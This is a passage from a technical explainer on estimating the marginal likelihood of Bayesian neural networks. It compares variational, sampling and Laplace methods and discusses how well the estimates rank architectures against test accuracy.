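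Suppose we leave Q at the uniform prior for the coin with eight heads in ten tosses. The average log-likelihood is −10 and the divergence from the prior is zero, so the bound is −10. The true log marginal likelihood is −6.20, and the gap of 3.80 nats is the divergence of the uniform distribution from the posterior.

Maximising the bound is similar to ordinary training. Each step draws weights from Q, computes the log-likelihood on a small batch, scales it to the full dataset and subtracts KL(Q, prior), which has an exact formula when both distributions are Gaussian. If each weight has its own Gaussian, the method stores a mean and a variance for every weight, twice as many numbers as ordinary training. With one draw per step, a step takes about as long as in ordinary training, but the random weights make the gradients noisier.

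### Independent weights

A posterior usually ties weights together, because a change in one can compensate for a change in another. A Q that treats the weights as independent cannot represent this. If the posterior is Gaussian with precision matrix H, the best independent Gaussians leave a gap of

½ (Σ log Hᵢᵢ − log det H)

The diagonal Laplace estimate has the same error in that case. For two weights, the gap is 0.83 nats when their posterior correlation is 0.9 and 1.96 nats when it is 0.99.

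The gap can be much larger with many weights. In the earlier example of the line y = wx, the single weight can be split into a sum of m small ones. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and a curvature of 100 from the data, the marginal likelihood is the same for every m.

| Number of pieces | Gap, nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 47.7 |

Suppose another model has a log marginal likelihood 20 nats below that of all these versions, and its bound has no gap. The bound then wrongly ranks that model above the versions with 100 and a million pieces. With a million pieces, the fitted Q gives the slope a variance of 0.9999, close to its prior variance, whereas the true posterior variance is 0.0099.

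Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that for fully connected regression networks with odd activation functions, such as tanh, the predictions of the best independent-weight Q converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The marginal likelihood converges to that of a Gaussian process, so the bound can fall as width grows even where the marginal likelihood hardly changes. The result does not hold for every activation function, and the proof's error bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width.

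*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell and colleagues, 2015) shows a milder version of the problem. Blundell and colleagues fitted independent Gaussians to networks with two hidden layers on MNIST. Under a Gaussian prior, widening both layers from 400 to 1,200 units raised the test error from 1.82% to 2.04%. Under a prior that mixed two Gaussians of different widths, the error fell from 1.36% to 1.32%. They measured test error, not how well the bound ranked the networks. The method also works on much larger networks. In 2024, Shen and colleagues used independent Gaussians to train networks as large as GPT-2 from scratch, with predictions that matched or beat those from standard training.

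A single-peaked Q also misses other solutions. If the posterior has k equal, well-separated copies of a solution and Q covers only one, the gap includes log k. Reordered hidden units cause the same error in the Laplace estimate.

### Richer distributions

Allowing correlations between weights takes a lot of memory, because the covariance matrix for ten million weights has about 5 × 10¹³ distinct entries. It also doesn't remove the gap if the posterior isn't Gaussian. *Towards Improved Learning in Gaussian Processes* (Li, John and Solin, 2022) tested this on Gaussian process classifiers, where a Q with full correlations is practical. It used four datasets of 208 to 1,540 points and compared the bound with a long sampling calculation at 441 settings of two hyperparameters. The gap between them clearly varied with the hyperparameters, whereas expectation propagation closely matched the sampling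 result.

Li and colleagues then kept the variational Q but chose the hyperparameters with a formula from expectation propagation instead of the bound. This raised test accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0% on a sonar dataset but made almost no difference on two of the others. A Q that is good enough for inference can therefore give a poor score for choosing a model.

Normalising flows are more flexible. A flow passes draws from a simple distribution through a chain of invertible neural networks, and the density of the result has an exact formula. Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025), in *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, found that flows trained by maximising the variational bound tended to collapse onto one region of the posterior, because the bound's gap grows much more when Q extends beyond the posterior than when it misses part of it. They reversed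 the divergence, which favours covering every region, and moved the target gradually from the prior to the posterior. On a model of a biochemical oscillator, which was far smaller than a neural network, their estimate of the marginal likelihood converged in a tenth of the time a widely used sampler needed. Zahraoui, Maturana-Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing evidence estimation through informed probability density approximation*, note that flows fitted to posterior samples have worked in up to 21 dimensions, but that nobody has systematically tested how they scale beyond that.

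### Draws from the prior and importance sampling

The simplest sampling estimate draws weights from the prior and averages their likelihoods. It is unbiased for any number of draws, but that is little help with a neural network. For the earlier classifier with a marginal likelihood of e^(−2,000), a million draws have a probability of about 10^(−863) of including a network that fits every label. Almost every run therefore returns zero, and the estimate is unbiased only because extremely rare runs return huge overestimates.

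Importance sampling draws from a better-placed distribution Q instead, and gives each draw the weight

p(D | w) p(w) / Q(w)

The average of these importance weights is again an unbiased estimate of p(D), and its accuracy depends on how much the weights vary. *Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal, 1998) says that N draws are worth roughly N/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the weights after rescaling them to average 1. For the coin with Q equal to the prior, v is 1.41, so 1,000 draws are worth about 415. But if the posterior is half as wide as Q in each of 100 independent directions, about 10¹⁸ draws are worth one.

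The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of p(D) is a biased estimate of log p(D), and on average it is too low. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) call it a stochastic lower bound in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. The chance that it exceeds log p(D) by more than b nats is below e^(−b), or 0.7% for five nats, but it can fall below log p(D) by any amount.

The variational bound is the logarithm of a single importance weight, averaged over draws from Q. Averaging K importance weights before taking the logarithm gives the importance-weighted bound, which is tighter and approaches log p(D) as K grows. For the coin with Q equal to the prior, 100 draws reduce the gap from 3.80 nats to about 0.007. A large gap is much harder to close. If the log weights are Gaussian and the variational bound is 1,000 nats too low, averaging a million weights raises the bound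 by only about 200 nats.

### The harmonic mean

One way to estimate the marginal likelihood from existing posterior samples is to take the harmonic mean of their likelihoods, because the average of 1/p(D | w) over the posterior is exactly 1/p(D).

The harmonic mean estimator is unreliable even for the coin. Biases below 0.3 contribute 30% of the average of 1/p(D | w), but only about one posterior draw in 1,700 is that low. A shorter run will usually miss them and overestimate the marginal likelihood. The usual error bar is not valid either, because the variance of 1/p(D | w) is infinite.

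In the Gaussian example with a vague prior, widening the prior lowers the marginal likelihood but hardly affects the posterior, so the samples and the harmonic mean of their likelihoods barely change. The prior's width affects the harmonic mean mainly through regions where posterior samples almost never fall. Radford Neal called the harmonic mean estimator the "worst Monte Carlo method ever" in the title of a 2008 blog post.

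### Annealed importance sampling

Importance sampling fails when Q and the posterior are far apart. Annealed importance sampling covers the distance in many short steps. It uses the tempered posteriors from the last section, which raise the likelihood to a power β. The powers rise from β₀ = 0 (the prior) to β_T = 1 (the posterior). One run works as follows:

1. Draw weights w₀ from the prior and set a running total to zero.
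2. Raise the power from β₀ to β₁, and add (β₁ − β₀) log p(D | w₀) to the total.
3. Move the weights to w₁ with a Markov chain step that leaves the tempered posterior at β₁ unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next power until β reaches 1.

The logarithm of the run's importance weight is the final total:

Σ (βₜ − βₜ₋₁) log p(D | wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

The estimate of p(D) is the average importance weight over many independent runs. The moves in step 3 could be small random changes that the algorithm accepts or rejects according to how they change the tempered posterior density. For neural networks, people usually prefer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the network's weights as the position of a moving particle and uses gradients to move it a long way before the accept-or-reject test.

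The estimate is unbiased even if the moves are poor. Neal proves this by treating the whole path of network weights as a single draw. The run's importance weight compares the probability of that path with the probability of the same path in reverse, starting from the posterior. If the moves do nothing, the method just averages over the prior, which is unbiased but useless. Better moves and more powers reduce the variance. With ideal moves and independent dimensions, the number of powers needed grows linearly with the number of dimensions, while the number of samples needed for plain importance sampling grows exponentially.

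Using more powers does not help if the runs miss an important region. Neal tested this on a six-dimensional distribution with two peaks, where the narrower peak held two thirds of the probability. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in the narrower peak, but their large importance weights made up for this, and the estimated normalising constant was 0.000766, compared with a true value of 0.000744. The first 100 runs that ended in the other peak, used alone, gave an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020, which is about 26 standard errors below the true value. A new batch of 100 runs would miss the narrower peak about 7% of the time. Using four times as many powers hardly changed the results.

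Reordered copies of a network do not cause this problem, because every copy is equally easy to reach from the prior. A run can end in any copy, and its importance weight estimates the integral over all the copies. Annealing from the prior therefore avoids the error of thousands of nats made by methods that cover only one peak.

### Thermodynamic integration

Thermodynamic integration uses the same tempered posteriors. In the derivation of WBIC, the average log-likelihood at power β was the slope of a curve that rises or falls from 0 to log p(D). Integrating the slope gives

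log p(D) = ∫ (average log-likelihood at power β) dβ, from β = 0 to 1

WBIC evaluates the slope at a single β, whereas thermodynamic integration evaluates it at many. For eight heads in ten tosses:

| β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | −10.00 | −6.43 | −5.83 | −5.59 | −5.46 |

Simpson's rule, which fits parabolas through the points, gives an estimate of −6.27 from these five values, compared with the exact −6.20. Most of the change happens near β = 0, so more of the powers should go there. Li and colleagues used 8,000 steps in their sampling calculation and set the power after step t to (t/8,000)⁴.

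The method's error comes from using a finite number of powers and from samples that do not represent the tempered posterior at each power. Unlike annealed importance sampling, it gives no guarantee when the moves are poor, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Sequential, nested and bridge sampling

Sequential Monte Carlo carries many settings of the network's weights, called particles, through the sequence of distributions. Whenever a few particles have nearly all the importance weight, it copies those with high importance weight and discards those with low importance weight. This concentrates computing time where it is useful, but if a region loses all its particles, the method may never find it again. The sequence can raise β or add data points one at a time. If it adds data points, the estimate is the chain-rule product described earlier.

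Nested sampling works through the prior from low likelihood to high:

1. Draw K points from the prior.
2. Remove the one with the lowest likelihood, and replace it with a draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher.
3. Repeat. Each replacement shrinks the remaining prior volume by a factor of about K/(K + 1).

The marginal likelihood is approximately the sum, over all steps, of the removed point's likelihood times the volume lost. If the networks that fit occupy e^(−2,000) of the prior and K is 1,000, reaching them takes about two million replacements, each of which needs several moves. The random shrinkage alone gives an error of about 1.4 nats. The usual analysis assumes that step 2 draws exact samples, but in practice people use a Markov chain.

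Bridge sampling combines samples from the posterior with samples from a fitted distribution Q. For almost any function h(w),

p(D) = (average of p(D | w) p(w) h(w) over Q) / (average of Q(w) h(w) over the posterior)

Choosing h = 1/Q gives importance sampling. If Q is the prior, choosing h = 1/[p(D | w) p(w)] gives the harmonic mean. The best choice is proportional to

1 / [ f₁ p(D | w) p(w) + f₂ p(D) Q(w) ]

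where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of samples from the posterior and from Q. This keeps any one draw from dominating. The formula contains p(D), so one starts with a guess and iterates.

Zahraoui and colleagues build Q by grouping parameters that depend strongly on each other and estimating the density of each small group. This gave accurate results on gravitational-wave problems with much less computation than standard methods. But their algorithm scores every possible group, and a network with a million weights has 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Bridge sampling also needs posterior samples that cover all the important regions, and such samples are hard to get for neural networks.

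### Bracketing the true value

Two estimators can agree and both be wrong. The two-sided check of Grosse and colleagues avoids this problem on simulated data. They draw parameters from the prior and use them to generate a dataset. Those parameters are an exact draw from the posterior for that dataset, because drawing the parameters first and then the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data from the marginal distribution and then the parameters from the posterior.

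Starting from this draw, they run annealed importance sampling in reverse, from the posterior to the prior. The reverse run gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(D), so its estimate of log p(D) is too high on average, while the forward estimate is too low. With ideal moves and four equal steps, the coin's forward and reverse estimates average −6.96 and −5.83, on either side of −6.20. With 100 steps, the averages differ by 0.045 nats. Once the two estimates agree to within a nat, they are very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats.

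They used the check to test other estimators on three models with hidden variables, each with 50 data points in 25 dimensions. They judged that an estimator needed an error below about 10 nats to tell such models apart. The table shows the root mean square error and running time of three methods.

| Model | Annealed | Sequential | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 7.0 nats, 38 seconds | 4.6 nats, 10 seconds | 5.7 nats, 51 seconds |
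| Low-rank matrix | 8.6 nats, 1.6 seconds | Above 10 nats | Above 10 nats |
| Binary attributes | 7.5 nats, 16.5 minutes | 4.7 nats, 69 minutes | 9.0 nats, 15.1 minutes |

On the clustering model, a variational fit took 0.1 seconds, but the best bound was 15 nats too low even after many restarts and a correction for relabelled clusters. Starting the optimiser at the true solution did not help, so the gap came from the form of the approximating distribution Q. BIC was less accurate than averaging over the prior. Combining 25 runs improved good estimates but hardly helped bad ones, so a few long runs were better than many short ones.

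The check needs simulated data, which here means labels generated by a network with random weights. These labels can be much easier or harder to fit than real ones. Grosse and colleagues regard success on simulated data as a rough guide to accuracy on real data, but not a guarantee of it.

### Sampling the weights of neural networks

Researchers have long used annealed importance sampling with some kinds of neural network, such as Boltzmann machines and deep generative models. But these applications fix the weights and average over hidden units or latent variables. Averaging over the weights themselves is harder, and the existing examples are small.

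Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, applied nested sampling to networks with at most 156 parameters, covering 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior. The networks predicted house prices, with 253 examples for training and another 253 for testing. Runs took up to 12 hours. Evidence and test performance correlated well. With fixed prior widths, ReLU networks had higher evidence and lower test error than tanh networks of the same shape. Networks that learned their prior widths and noise level did better still on both measures. An evidence-weighted average over networks had a test error of 0.173, compared with 0.179 for the best single network.

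This supports MacKay's early finding without relying on his Gaussian approximation. But the evidence is limited, because all the results come from one small dataset and much of the correlation comes from differences between three groups of models. Javid and colleagues also averaged the marginal likelihoods over ten random splits before taking the logarithm, so the split with the highest value could dominate a model's score.

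Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, used thermodynamic integration to compare a network with one hidden layer of 40 units to a network with three such layers. The layer sizes give 10,690 and 13,970 weights. The data were 500 MNIST digits, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. They fitted independent Gaussians around one trained solution and moved from there, rather than from the prior, to the posterior through 100 intermediate distributions. Each calculation needed more than two million passes through the 500 images, and they repeated it 28 times for each network.

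The log marginal likelihood was about −153 for the shallow network and −2,485 for the deep one. The standard deviations over repeats were 13 and 173 nats, so sampling noise does not explain the difference of 2,332. Random guessing would score −1,151, far above the deep network, even though the deep network could fit all the training labels. Sampling from one starting solution may miss equivalent solutions with the hidden units reordered, but counting them would add only about 110 nats per hidden layer. The prior was uniform and 50 times as wide as the usual initialisation range, and Baldock and Marzari note that a different prior or more data could reverse the result. They did not compare the two networks' test errors, so we can't tell whether the network with the higher marginal likelihood generalised better.

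*Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (Millard, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to larger networks, which are convolutional and have 61,706 and 96,658 weights. It reports accuracy and running time but no marginal likelihoods. On MNIST, using all the data at every step took nearly three hours on an A100 chip and gave 98.0% accuracy. Using 500 images for the first 90% of the steps and all the data for the rest took 26 minutes and gave 97.8%. This shortcut works for predictions, but an estimate of the marginal likelihood would also have to include the sudden jump from 500 images to the full dataset, which is the kind of jump annealing is designed to avoid.

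Other recent progress comes from astronomy, where *High-Dimensional Bayesian Model Comparison in Cosmology with GPU-accelerated Nested Sampling* (2025) uses a version of nested sampling designed to run many calculations in parallel on graphics chips. Javid and colleagues found such chips slower than ordinary processors for their tiny networks, but larger networks would make better use of them.

### Why large networks remain out of reach

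Each gradient and each accept-or-reject test in these methods normally requires a pass through the whole training set. Ordinary training might use a few hundred passes, so two million passes through 50,000 images would take about as much computing as training the same network ten thousand times.

Small batches require less computation but make the log-likelihood estimate noisy. Suppose the log-likelihoods of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.5. An estimate for 60,000 images from a batch of 500 then has a standard deviation of about 1,340 nats. If annealed importance sampling uses a fresh batch at each of 10,000 equal steps, the noise in a run's total has a standard deviation of only 13 nats. But the method exponentiates that total, so the noise multiplies the expected importance weight by about e⁹⁰. The marginal likelihood estimate is then no longer unbiased, and its logarithm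 is no longer a stochastic lower bound. Batches also distort the moves between steps.

Sampling is also difficult when the posterior has separated regions, because a chain near β = 1 rarely crosses between them. If chains run at many temperatures and those at adjacent temperatures swap weights, a stuck network can escape at high temperature, but the extra chains multiply the computation. Baldock and Marzari used up to 112 temperatures this way when they studied how temperature affects test error.

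Sampling is also awkward for tuning. The derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to the prior precision λ has a simple form for P weights with a shared Gaussian prior:

P / (2λ) − ½ (average of ‖w‖² over the posterior)

We can therefore estimate the gradient without estimating p(D) itself. But each change in λ changes the posterior, so the sampler has to converge again before the next step. The alternative is to compute p(D) on a grid. Li and colleagues ran three annealing runs of 8,000 steps at each of their 441 settings, which came to more than ten million steps per dataset for only two hyperparameters. The variational bound is much more convenient because one backward pass gives gradients for both Q and the hyperparameters. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of variational autoencoders, generative models whose decoder weights, often millions of them, are trained with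 such a bound as if they were hyperparameters.

### Comparison of the methods

In the table, bias refers to the estimate of log p(D), and the network sizes come from the studies described above.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Cost | Largest network tested | Use for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational bound | Too low by KL(Q, posterior) | Low | Similar to training, with about twice the memory | GPT-2, for predictions only | Cheap gradients, but a varying gap |
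| Importance sampling | Too low | Extreme unless Q is very close | One pass per draw | None | Poor |
| Harmonic mean | Too high with exact samples | Can be infinite | Posterior samples | None | Poor |
| Annealed importance sampling | Too low, less so with more steps | High if runs miss a region | Thousands of passes or more per run | None with sampled weights | Small grids |
| Thermodynamic integration | Either way | 13 and 173 nats in the 2019 test | Over two million passes in the 2019 test | 13,970 weights | Small grids |
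| Sequential Monte Carlo | Too low, less so with more particles | Falls with more particles | Passes for every particle | 96,658 weights, no marginal likelihood reported | Small grids |
| Nested sampling | Either way, usually too low | Falls with more points | Up to 12 hours for 156 parameters | 156 parameters | Small grids |
| Bridge sampling | Either way | Low if Q and the samples cover the posterior | Posterior samples and a fitted Q | None | Poor |

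## Ranking architectures by estimated marginal likelihood

Nobody knows the error of any marginal likelihood estimate for a large network, and it could be thousands of nats. The estimates can still rank networks correctly by marginal likelihood if they are all too low by the same amount. Two groups have tested rankings by the Laplace estimate on image classifiers. One reported a rank correlation of 0.97 between the estimate and test accuracy, and the other found that the correlation could be negative.

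### A strong correlation on photographs

Immer and colleagues trained about 40 networks on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes respectively, they compared plain convolutional networks with residual networks, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. On Fashion-MNIST they compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. The networks ranged in size from 566 to 27.5 million weights.

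Each layer had its own prior precision, which was adjusted every five epochs to raise the estimated marginal likelihood. This was the diagonal Laplace estimate, chosen because it needs little computation. The networks had no normalisation layers, because these conflict with a Gaussian prior. After 250 epochs, the networks were ranked by their final estimates.

Spearman's rank correlation between the estimated marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST. Residual networks generally had higher estimates than plain ones, although some had far more weights, and extra width raised the estimate more than extra depth did. Immer and colleagues think the correlation was lower on Fashion-MNIST because the estimate often selects a much smaller network over a slightly better one.

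The difference in accuracy was sometimes larger. On Fashion-MNIST, the network with the highest estimate, −0.341 nats per label, had 2,296 weights and was 89.8% accurate. The most accurate network had 1.6 million weights, an accuracy of 93.4% and an estimate of −0.436. Choosing the network with the highest estimate would therefore have led to 55% more errors than choosing the most accurate one.

Immer and colleagues compared their method with cross-validation for setting the prior precision, but not for choosing among these architectures. A rough calculation suggests that validation would have done better here. With 6,000 held-out images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a gap of 3.6 points would be easy to detect.

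### Correlations within each type of network

A correlation between estimated marginal likelihood and accuracy across a mixture of network types can come mostly from differences between the types. The published results list each network's accuracy, estimated marginal likelihood and size, so we can calculate the correlation within each type and compare it with the correlation between accuracy and a much cruder score, the number of weights.

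| Dataset | Networks | Correlation of accuracy with the estimate | Correlation of accuracy with the number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 plain convolutional | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24 residual | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15 fully connected | 0.40 | −0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22 convolutional | −0.28 | 0.98 |

Across all 44 CIFAR-100 networks, the number of weights has a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, barely below the 0.97 for the marginal likelihood. The networks range in accuracy from 24% to 74%, and many are too small to fit the training data. Almost any measure of capacity would therefore rank them well, which weakens the 0.97 as evidence that the marginal likelihood predicts generalisation.

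The estimate was more informative than network size in two of the four rows. It ranked the residual networks better than size did. Among the fully connected networks, higher estimates tended to go with higher accuracy, while more weights went with lower accuracy.

Among the convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST it got the direction wrong. The positive correlation for the whole dataset comes largely from the gap between the two types, since every convolutional network had a higher estimate than every fully connected one, and all but two were also more accurate than the best of them. (For the 37 networks in the published list, the overall coefficient works out at 0.64 rather than 0.69.)

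The diagonal approximation could be enough to explain the wrong order. For a larger convolutional network on this dataset, the diagonal estimate was 0.17 nats per label below the Kronecker-factored one. The two networks compared above differ by only 0.095.

The estimate also differs between networks that perform almost equally well. Immer and colleagues trained residual networks with 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10, five times each. The average estimate fell with every increase in depth, from −0.876 to −0.937 nats per label, a total of about 3,000 nats over the training set. Test accuracy stayed between 85.6% and 86.1%, and the test log-likelihood improved slightly, from −0.46 to −0.44.

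### The same architectures with a fixed prior

Lotfi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 of the plain and residual architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the Kronecker-factored version of the estimate and measured the accuracy of a model average over 20 draws from the fitted Gaussian. In their first test they did not tune the prior, and every weight in every network had the same prior precision.

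With a precision of 100, the estimate was positively correlated with test accuracy on CIFAR-100. As the precision fell to 0.1 and then 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, and also when the accuracy was that of the single trained network instead of the model average.

The test log-likelihood is a fairer target, but the estimate did not predict it reliably either. On CIFAR-100, the correlation again turned negative at low precision. At a precision of around 0.1, it was still positive among the residual networks but already negative among the plain ones. On CIFAR-10, there was almost no correlation even at the high precision.

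The Laplace formula shows how the prior precision can reverse a ranking. Each direction in weight space lowers the estimate by ½ log(1 + h/λ), where h is the curvature from the data and λ is the prior precision. Reducing λ from 100 to 0.001 lowers the estimate by up to a further 5.8 nats for each direction that the data determine well. If one network has 10,000 more such directions than another, its estimate drops by up to 58,000 nats relative to the other's, or more than one nat per label on 50,000 images. As the precision falls, the ranking goes from depending mostly on how well the networks fit, which favours large ones, to depending mostly on how many directions the data determine, which favours small ones.

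The same reversal can happen when the marginal likelihood is exact. For example, suppose a linear regression has 50,000 points, a noise variance of 1 and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The larger of two models has 90 extra inputs, each with an estimated coefficient of 0.015. The Laplace formula is exact here because the posterior is Gaussian.

| Prior precision | Larger model's lead in log marginal likelihood | Larger model's lead in test log-likelihood, per point |
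|---|---|---|
| 100 | 225 nats | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | −291 nats | 0.010 |

The last column assumes that the true coefficients are also 0.015. The larger model predicts better under both priors but has the higher marginal likelihood under only one.

### One precision per network or one per layer

Lotfi and colleagues then fitted the prior to the data, using the online procedure of Immer and colleagues. With one tuned precision per network, the correlation between the estimate and accuracy was positive over all the networks but still negative among the plain convolutional networks alone. The overall correlation was positive only because the residual networks were included. With one tuned precision per layer, the correlation was higher.

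The two groups' results are therefore compatible. Immer and colleagues tuned each layer separately, and when Lotfi and colleagues did the same, they also found a positive correlation. MacKay had similarly found in 1992 that forcing all weights to decay at the same rate made the correlation much poorer.

The tuning selected high precisions, the range where the fixed-prior experiment had also given a positive correlation. Lotfi and colleagues object that there is no general rule for how many precisions to tune. One was enough for the residual networks but too few for the plain ones, which they could tell only from test accuracy. A user who needs held-out data to check whether the ranking works could use those data to rank the networks directly.

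### Laplace error, a poor prior or a real gap

A Laplace estimate may rank networks badly for three reasons. It may be far from the true marginal likelihood. It may be accurate but use an unsuitable prior, in which case a better prior would put the networks in the right order. Or the exact marginal likelihood, even under a sensible prior, may rank the networks differently from their performance on new data.

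A poor prior is certainly part of the explanation at the lowest precisions. A convolutional layer with 32 input channels and 3-by-3 filters has 288 inputs per unit. In a random ReLU network with a prior precision of 100, each such layer multiplies the typical size of the outputs by 1.2. With a precision of 0.001, each layer multiplies it by 380, and five layers multiply it by about eight trillion. Before any training, networks drawn from this prior assign almost all the probability to a single class for nearly every image, so the prior does not represent anyone's actual beliefs.

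Giving all 25 networks the same precision also gave them quite different priors over functions. With only eight channels and a precision of 100, for example, each layer shrinks the outputs to 0.6 times their size instead of enlarging them.

There is also evidence that the Laplace approximation is inaccurate. When Lotfi and colleagues averaged predictions over the fitted Gaussian, they had to reduce its variance, typically by a factor of between 10 and 1,000, to avoid very low accuracies. The Gaussian evidently includes many weight settings that classify badly. If the true posterior is much narrower, the estimate omits a large part of the complexity penalty, about 2.3 nats for each direction in which the variance is a hundred times too large. That would make the estimate too high, but omitting the other copies of each solution lowers it, so the direction of the total error is unknown.

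The real gap is the hardest to demonstrate in these networks. We know from exactly solvable models that it exists, and the large-sample theory predicts it for datasets of intermediate size. But observing it in a residual network would require the exact marginal likelihood, which no one has.

Varying the precision does not separate the three, because it changes both the prior and the error of the Laplace estimate, and an improvement after tuning could come from either. The experiment still shows that the estimate can rank networks wrongly for reasons that have almost nothing to do with how well they predict. That is enough to refute the advice to train two networks under any convenient prior and keep the one with the higher estimate.

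Another experiment by Lotfi and colleagues seems at first to isolate the real gap. They trained six well-known image classifiers, with 62,000 to 20 million weights, on 250 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The diagonal Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood was positively correlated with test log-likelihood for small training sets and negatively correlated for large ones. They see this as the same pattern as in their sine and cosine example.

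But their estimate also fell as the number of weights rose. A score that always ranked the smallest network first would produce the same change of sign if small networks have better test log-likelihood with few images and worse with many. Two of the six networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet121, also contain normalisation layers in their standard versions, and these layers cause the problems with the Laplace estimate that Antorán and colleagues described. The results therefore fit Laplace error as well as they fit a real gap.

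Repeating the nested sampling of Javid and colleagues on very small networks at several fixed precisions, and computing the Laplace estimate for each, could show how much of the reversal comes from estimation error and how much from the prior. The answer might differ for networks with millions of weights.

### When validation loss also ranks badly

Some of the marginal likelihood's disagreement with accuracy also appears in the test log-likelihood. In Lotfi and colleagues' experiment, the largest plain convolutional networks at a precision of 0.1 were relatively accurate but had poor test log-likelihoods because they were overconfident.

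The same thing happened with held-out data when Lotfi and colleagues computed the validation log-likelihood of each single trained network on CIFAR-100. It correlated positively with the model average's test accuracy among the plain networks but not among the residual ones, and the correlation across all the networks was negative. The correlation became positive when they averaged the predictions over the fitted Gaussian before computing the log-likelihood. The conditional marginal likelihood, tested on the same networks, also had a positive correlation. A validation set can therefore give a poor ranking if one measures the wrong quantity on it, and someone who wants accuracy should measure validation accuracy.

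### Cold posteriors

If the prior and likelihood were right, the Bayesian posterior would give the best predictions on average. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that deep networks often predict better with a cold posterior, which raises the likelihood, and in some versions also the prior, to a power greater than one. This concentrates the posterior on the weights that fit best.

For the coin with eight heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior, raising the likelihood to the fifth power treats the ten tosses as if they were fifty. The model-averaged probability of heads on the next toss rises from 75% to 79%. This improves the prediction if the coin's true probability of heads is 80%, but worsens it if the coin is fair.

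The cold-posterior effect matters for ranking because every factor in the chain-rule product is a prediction from the ordinary, untempered posterior. If a network predicts much better with a colder posterior, its marginal likelihood still reflects the worse predictions. The size of the effect can differ between architectures, and when it does, the ranking is less reliable.

The Gaussian prior may contribute to the cold-posterior effect. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) examined the weights of networks after ordinary training. In fully connected networks, very large weights were more common than they would be under a Gaussian, while in convolutional and residual networks, the weights at neighbouring positions in a filter were strongly correlated. Priors with these properties improved performance on several image datasets. They reduced the cold-posterior effect in fully connected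 networks but slightly increased it in residual networks, so the Gaussian prior cannot be the whole explanation. Changing the shape of the prior, and not just its precision, may therefore help one type of network more than another.

The likelihood may also contribute to the cold-posterior effect, particularly with data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The copies are not independent observations, so it is unclear how much evidence they should count as. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used very long sampling runs and found that the effect largely disappeared without augmentation.

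Immer and colleagues dealt with augmentation on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the log-likelihood by five, the same operation as in the coin example. The result is no longer the probability of the training labels. Among their residual networks, the 20-layer network had the highest estimate without augmentation and the 44-layer network had the highest with it, although the 44-layer network's lead was within the standard errors.

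### Choosing a network to forecast blood glucose

A more cautious approach is to use the marginal likelihood to propose architectures, then choose among them using held-out data. Islam, Deighan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting*. Their networks predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes from recent readings, meals and insulin doses. The data are noisy and limited, and a network that works for one patient may fail for another.

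Their procedure sorts the candidate architectures into levels of increasing capacity and starts with the lowest:

1. Train the candidates in the level as Bayesian networks and estimate the marginal likelihood of each.
2. Put the candidates with the highest estimates on a shortlist.
3. Test the shortlist on held-out data, and accept a network only if its forecasts, including their uncertainty, meet a tolerance set in advance.
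4. Stop if a network passes. Otherwise move up a level.

If no network passes at any level, the result is that none is good enough. The score also averages over the width of the prior and the noise level, whereas the first test of Lotfi and colleagues used one fixed precision.

Islam and colleagues tried this on simulated patients, recorded data from real patients and synthetic heart signals. They found that networks with a high plausibility, meaning a large share of the posterior probability among the candidates, did not always pass validation. This is unsurprising, because plausibility only compares the candidates with each other. If the best of several candidates leads the next by 10 nats, it has a plausibility of over 99.99%, even if all of them forecast badly. The marginal likelihood therefore cannot replace the validation step, though it may still have ranked the candidates correctly.

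This design may leave the best network off the shortlist. In the Fashion-MNIST results of Immer and colleagues, validating only the five networks with the highest estimates would have found one with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the top-ranked network and 93.4% for the most accurate network overall. Grouping the networks by size before ranking them may also help. Among the four convolutional networks with about 25,000 weights, the one with the highest estimate is only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the best.

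## The conditional marginal likelihood

A vague or badly placed prior lowers the marginal likelihood mainly through the first factors of the chain-rule product, when the model has seen little data. Someone who will train on 50,000 images has little reason to care how well the network predicts after ten. Lotfi and colleagues therefore drop the early factors. If we condition on the first m of n points, the conditional log marginal likelihood is

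log p(dₘ₊₁, …, dₙ | d₁, …, dₘ) = log p(dₘ₊₁ | d₁, …, dₘ) + … + log p(dₙ | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)

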